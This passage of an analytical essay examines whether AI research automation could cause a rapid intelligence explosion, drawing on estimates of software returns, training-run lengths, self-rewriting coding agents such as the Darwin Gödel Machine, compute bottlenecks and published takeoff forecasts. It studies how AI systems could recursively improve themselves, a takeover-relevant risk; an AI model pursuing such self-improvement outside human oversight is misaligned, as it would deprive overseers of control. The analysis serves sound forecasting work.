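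The evidence for this effect is suggestive but limited. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments with at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation to 100,000 times as much compute. Their method implies an efficiency gain of 2.23-fold a year, less than most other estimates, but they did not test improvements in training data or in post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little. He thinks better data are a more likely explanation than scale.

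Researchers may also have found ideas that work best at large scale because those were the ideas they needed. While compute was growing quickly, companies had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI limited to fixed compute might look for different improvements and find more of them than the historical record implies, though nobody knows how many exist.

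Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates leave out progress in post-training and in the software that lets a model use tools. They also measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running each one. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall, but running efficiency may still be improving faster than training efficiency.

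Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he had thought, because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. He still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

The estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. To assess the present, Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, r × a × b > 1. They set r at 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. For b, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which multiplying training compute by 2.7 has raised scores by about 6.5 points.

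The remaining parameter is a, the effect of better AI on research. If r is 1, each additional point on the index has to raise total research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%, to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The observed gain is smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

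Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, and because labour is only one part of research effort. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be a gain of 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

However, 9% is an average, and the effect seems to be increasing. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the early points would be worth about 6% each and the recent ones about 19%, which is above the threshold. Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses between next steps in research. Models from 2025 did as well as human researchers, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time.

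The 15% threshold depends on an uncertain estimate of r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The observed 9%, taken at face value, would then exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. The calibration is not strong evidence that acceleration has become self-sustaining, but the data are too poor to show that this point is far off.

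### How much research does AI already do?

Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic had largely handed over 26% of its research and development to Claude by August 2026, up from 1% in March. These figures rely on ratings that Anthropic produced with its own models, so the models' mistakes could distort them.

A share of 26% doesn't by itself imply a large speed-up. By Amdahl's law, if that 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do only about 35% more. The gain is probably larger because Claude also helps with the remaining 74%. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is more striking than the 26% itself, but the remaining work may be harder to hand over.

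METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This speedup includes the effects of more compute and more staff, so it doesn't establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Epoch AI found signs of higher output in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It reports that the share of working days on which contributors completed very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This measure is based on actual work, not on employees' beliefs about their own productivity. But it tracks how often people complete unusually large contributions, so a fourfold rise needn't mean four times as much useful code, let alone four times as much research progress.

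By contrast, Naam argues in his 2026 critique of METR's time horizons that AI's ability to do real research tasks at OpenAI has lagged far behind the benchmark trend. If he is right, better benchmark scores add less to research than the index implies, and a is lower. But he has only a few months of data, which can't settle whether a is rising.

METR tested the returns to automated research more directly with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% of extra speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human work kept producing gains.

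The comparison rests on a single agent run and a task that people had already optimized heavily. If other research tasks behave the same way, a company could make only limited progress by running many more copies of its current model. The copies would soon use up the easy improvements, and further progress would require a more capable model.

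## Could one round of improvement take days instead of months?

A more capable model can't speed up research until someone has built it and put it to work. The generation time is the length of one full round, from starting work on a better system to using it in the next round. The standard equation leaves out this delay, so every small gain in efficiency immediately adds to the workforce and growth compounds continuously.

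Real feedback rises in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The noise gets louder about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. A smooth equation describes such short steps well enough, but a round of AI research can take months or years.

Suppose a system's capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A². If it grows continuously, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the system instead gains A² at the end of each round, and each round takes one unit of time, A is only 2 at that point and reaches 6, 42 and 1,806 after the next three rounds.

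### Why large gains alone can't produce a singularity

If every round takes at least a day, AI can complete at most 365 rounds in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability after a year is still finite, even if every round multiplies it by a million. AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before some date to pass every finite level by then.

An endless sequence of improvement rounds can fit into a fixed period only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total. Rounds of 100 days, 50 days, 25 days and so on all fit into 200 days, but if rounds shrink only as slowly as those in Moravec's series (1, ½, ⅓ and so on), their total length eventually exceeds any fixed period.

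Once infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, the size of the gains hardly matters. If each round takes half as long as the one before, a gain of one point per round takes the AI past every level before day 200. The gains can even shrink, as long as their sum has no limit. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on are enough, but gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on are not, because they never add up to more than 2. Ord's theorem is that stepwise growth has a singularity exactly when the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and the gains don't.

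Doubling times can shorten even if each round of improvement takes just as long. For example, if successive monthly rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from 30 days to less than four. In the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, the tenth doubling takes 12 days, but the equation doesn't establish that a company could build and deploy a better system that quickly.

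However, the theorem is about infinity, and a hundredfold gain in four weeks needs only a few rounds if each round's gain is large enough.

| Length of a round | Complete rounds in four weeks | Gain per round for a hundredfold total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | Impossible |
| 4 weeks | 1 | 100-fold |
| 1 week | 4 | 3.2-fold |
| 1 day | 28 | 18% |
| 1 hour | 672 | 0.7% |

### From human pace to machine pace

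Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per round can get arbitrarily close to zero, and he sketches four phases of an intelligence explosion. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a machine pace. Finally, AI approaches some ceiling and progress levels off.

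Suppose, for illustration, that the first round takes 100 days, each later round is 10% shorter than the last, no round can take less than a week, and every round makes AI 20% more capable. The rounds would then keep getting shorter for about two and a half years, by which time AI would be some 115 times as capable. After that, capability would grow by 20% a week, and the next hundredfold gain would take about six months.

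Ord adds that progress could become dangerously fast even without these changes in the shape of the curve. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, every year would bring a decade of progress.

### How long does it take to train a new model?

Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year, based on 38 models released since 2020. But very long runs aren't worthwhile, because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and overtake an earlier one. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI has since lowered the estimate to about nine months and expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027.

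The same reasoning suggests that training would get shorter if progress sped up. Postponing the start of a run by a day loses one day of training but gains one day's improvement in chips and algorithms. With a fixed finishing date, the best length is

L = 1 / g

where g is the continuous growth rate of chips and algorithms combined. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which together make 4.05-fold. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is 1.40, so L is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the best length would be about six weeks, and if they doubled every week, ten days.

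A shorter training run on the same chips uses less compute, so a company has to use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new method halves the compute a model needs, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) estimates how much this delays acceleration. Its central case assumes that software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. Halving the training time requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme scenario, where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

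This estimate assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually before AI takes over all the research. The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs still take 100 days. Forethought modelled that case with software progress already at about ten times its recent pace. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
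|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought presents this analysis as a rough research note. In its model, the AI is retrained continuously instead of in separate rounds, which probably biases the result toward fast growth. Even so, the fastest case with retraining takes more than three months.

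### What can improve without a new model?

If training a new model takes three months, AI can't become superhuman within four weeks by training its successor from scratch. It would need to improve an existing model in shorter rounds. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that training time is a bottleneck but argue that workarounds could still allow a runaway feedback loop. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

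One workaround is to continue training an existing model. The Chinese company DeepSeek took nearly two months to train its V3 base model on 2,048 chips, then turned it into R1-Zero in about eight days on 512 chips. This further training used problems with checkable answers and reinforced whatever had led to correct ones. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

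Cheaper changes can also improve a model a lot. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such changes, including extra training and the use of tools, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most raised performance on the relevant benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

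It is less clear that a company could repeat such gains every week. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models solved at least as many problems as their further-trained versions when both could try each problem hundreds of times. That suggests the extra training mainly helped the models find answers already within their reach. If so, the gains would run out, and the company would need to train a better base model to get more. But companies have since put far more compute into this kind of training, so the finding may not hold for current models.

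### An agent that rewrites its own tools

A round of improvement is faster when it changes only the software around the model. An AI agent consists of a language model and the instructions, tools and code that controls what the model sees and does next. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites this surrounding software. It only has to test whether a change is worthwhile, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove it.

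The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one simple agent. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, usually one that scores well or has had few descendants. That agent examines a record of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its code. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still works. Keeping weaker versions helps because a change that looks useless at first may make a later improvement possible.

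After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better ways to view and edit files and had learned to make several attempts and choose the best one. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per round.

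This is real self-improvement with a very short generation time. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50% in two weeks, a fourfold increase in the odds of solving a task. But the language model stayed the same, so the agent could only get more out of abilities the model already had. Ord thinks an agent that keeps redesigning the software around a fixed model would make some improvements but would be very unlikely to take off, because that software is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Better file-editing tools, for instance, won't help a model choose a promising research question.

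### A hundred experiments a night

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *Autoresearch*, a small program that lets an AI agent run experiments unattended. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks its score on text it hasn't seen. It keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight, on one graphics chip.

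Karpathy let an agent work on his training code for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Those changes also helped on a model twice as deep, and together they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, so the agent found improvements that an expert had missed.

If every two days brought another gain of that size, training would be about five times as fast after four weeks. The gains would more likely shrink, as METR found when its agents worked on NanoGPT.

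The agent that designs the experiments is also a separate model, much larger than the one it improves, and it is no better at its job after 700 experiments than before. Although the experiments take minutes, a round of recursive self-improvement still takes months, because a company would have to apply the discoveries to the training of its next large model.

Short loops can still add up. If further training, better tools and cheaper running each brought a 4.6-fold gain, together they would bring a gain of about a hundredfold without a new full-scale training run. This would happen only once, because each gain depends on slack in the existing system. The total also assumes that the gains don't overlap, but making several attempts at each problem, for example, may bring much of the same benefit as further training.

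### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

Not every experiment can be as small as Karpathy's. If the value of some ideas is only clear near full scale, a huge AI workforce would have to wait for time on the company's chips. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

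With a fixed amount of compute, adding researchers can increase research effort without limit if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu got two conflicting estimates of this elasticity from the spending of four AI companies, 2.58 and −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace compute at all.

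The conflict comes from whether we count what the companies bought as computing power or as experiments nearly the size of their largest models. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger proportion. This makes compute look like a good substitute for labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at nearly their size became more expensive relative to pay. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without such experiments.

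The next table applies the paper's formula to a thousandfold increase in labour while compute stays fixed, assuming labour and compute start out equally important.

| Elasticity | Growth in research effort | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold | None |
| 1 | 32-fold | None |
| 0.89 | 16-fold | About 300-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | No growth | No growth |

An elasticity slightly below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large burst. The 0.89 row uses the estimate Whitfill and Wu got from their first method when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar to their original one, although it falls on the other side of 1.

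The data behind the second method are weaker still. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck in the second case, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. Small experiments don't necessarily remove it either. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is just as informative as a full-scale one, a company can run a thousand times as many, but that is a one-time gain. To keep accelerating on fixed compute, AI would have to become steadily better at predicting full-scale results from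 small experiments.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

Some delays would remain even with unlimited chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at the same time, but someone would have to build it first.

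In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that existing tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine. He calls these tools parallelization technology and mentions Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. If a company could run 20 million AI researchers but coordinate only 100,000, doubling the number of researchers would add no useful effort.

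The standard result still holds if parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than technology in general, a slower explosion still occurs. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. In this model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs.

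AI research is hard to do in parallel, partly because many computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't necessarily make each one faster. Even if training sped up in proportion to the number of chips, an experiment with 1% of the compute of a 90-day run would take most of a day on the same machines, so only about 30 could run one after another in four weeks. By contrast, AlphaZero's chess games took so little computation that it played millions of them in nine hours.

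The researchers also need to have different ideas. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI copies can share code and results immediately and don't need years of education. Trammell thinks that replacing people with AI could cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, and that developers should eventually be able to make the copies more diverse.

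A one-time jump might be enough to make AI superhuman within weeks, even if progress didn't keep accelerating forever. But hardly anyone has studied how large the jump would be. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

### Published forecasts

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), one of the best-known forecasts, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He put that gain at 100,000-fold or more. He regarded compute for experiments as the main bottleneck but thought AI could use it ten times as effectively, for example by choosing experiments better and making fewer mistakes. A 100,000-fold gain spread steadily over a year would amount to a gain of about 2.4-fold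 every four weeks.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ran many simulations with different assumptions instead of making a single forecast. Their starting point is AI that can replace each of a company's researchers with 30 equally able copies, all thinking at 30 times human speed. Compute stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the work to check whether it is safe. They measure the results in years of overall AI progress at its recent pace:

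| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years' worth of progress is roughly the step from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Because this step would start from AI that can already do all the research, Davidson and Houlden expect it to produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many broad fields. Their probabilities come from a simple model with guessed inputs, and they say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. A version of the model that allows for retraining leads to the same broad conclusions.

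We can also apply their assumptions to the first four weeks. Recent AI progress has been equivalent to increasing compute about tenfold each year. They attribute half of that, on a log scale, to software, or about 3.2-fold a year. They assume full automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

| Initial speed-up of software progress | Gain in the first four weeks |
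|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2-fold |
| 8 times | 2-fold |
| 32 times | 17-fold |
| 52 times | 100-fold |

A hundredfold gain in four weeks requires a larger speed-up than any in the range, so on these assumptions progress would have to accelerate further within the four weeks. That can happen if r is high. Davidson and Houlden allow values up to 3.6, but their median is 1.2, which makes acceleration gradual. In the 10% of simulations with ten years' progress in four months, at least one four-week period must bring a hundredfold gain or more, but it may not be the first four weeks.

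Davidson and Houlden cite two forecasters, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion driven by software alone would raise algorithmic efficiency more than tenfold.

The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is towards the fast end of the range. As Davidson and Houlden summarize it, AI takes eight months to get from superhuman coding to vastly superhuman AI research, and another five to become superintelligent in every intellectual field. They estimate that this is about ten years of progress in 13 months, and their own model gives a roughly 20% chance of faster progress.

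In December 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a new model that moved their forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because they expected less help from AI that can do only part of the research. In April 2026, they moved their forecasts earlier. These revisions mostly concern when the process starts, and a later start doesn't by itself make the process slower.

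The original forecast of 13 months came from estimating how long people would need for each stage without AI, then dividing by how much AI would speed up the work. It assumed that AI would speed up algorithmic progress about 250-fold by the time it was vastly superhuman at AI research. A year of human progress would then take a day and a half, so AI would have to find and test nearly all of its improvements without waiting for a large training run.
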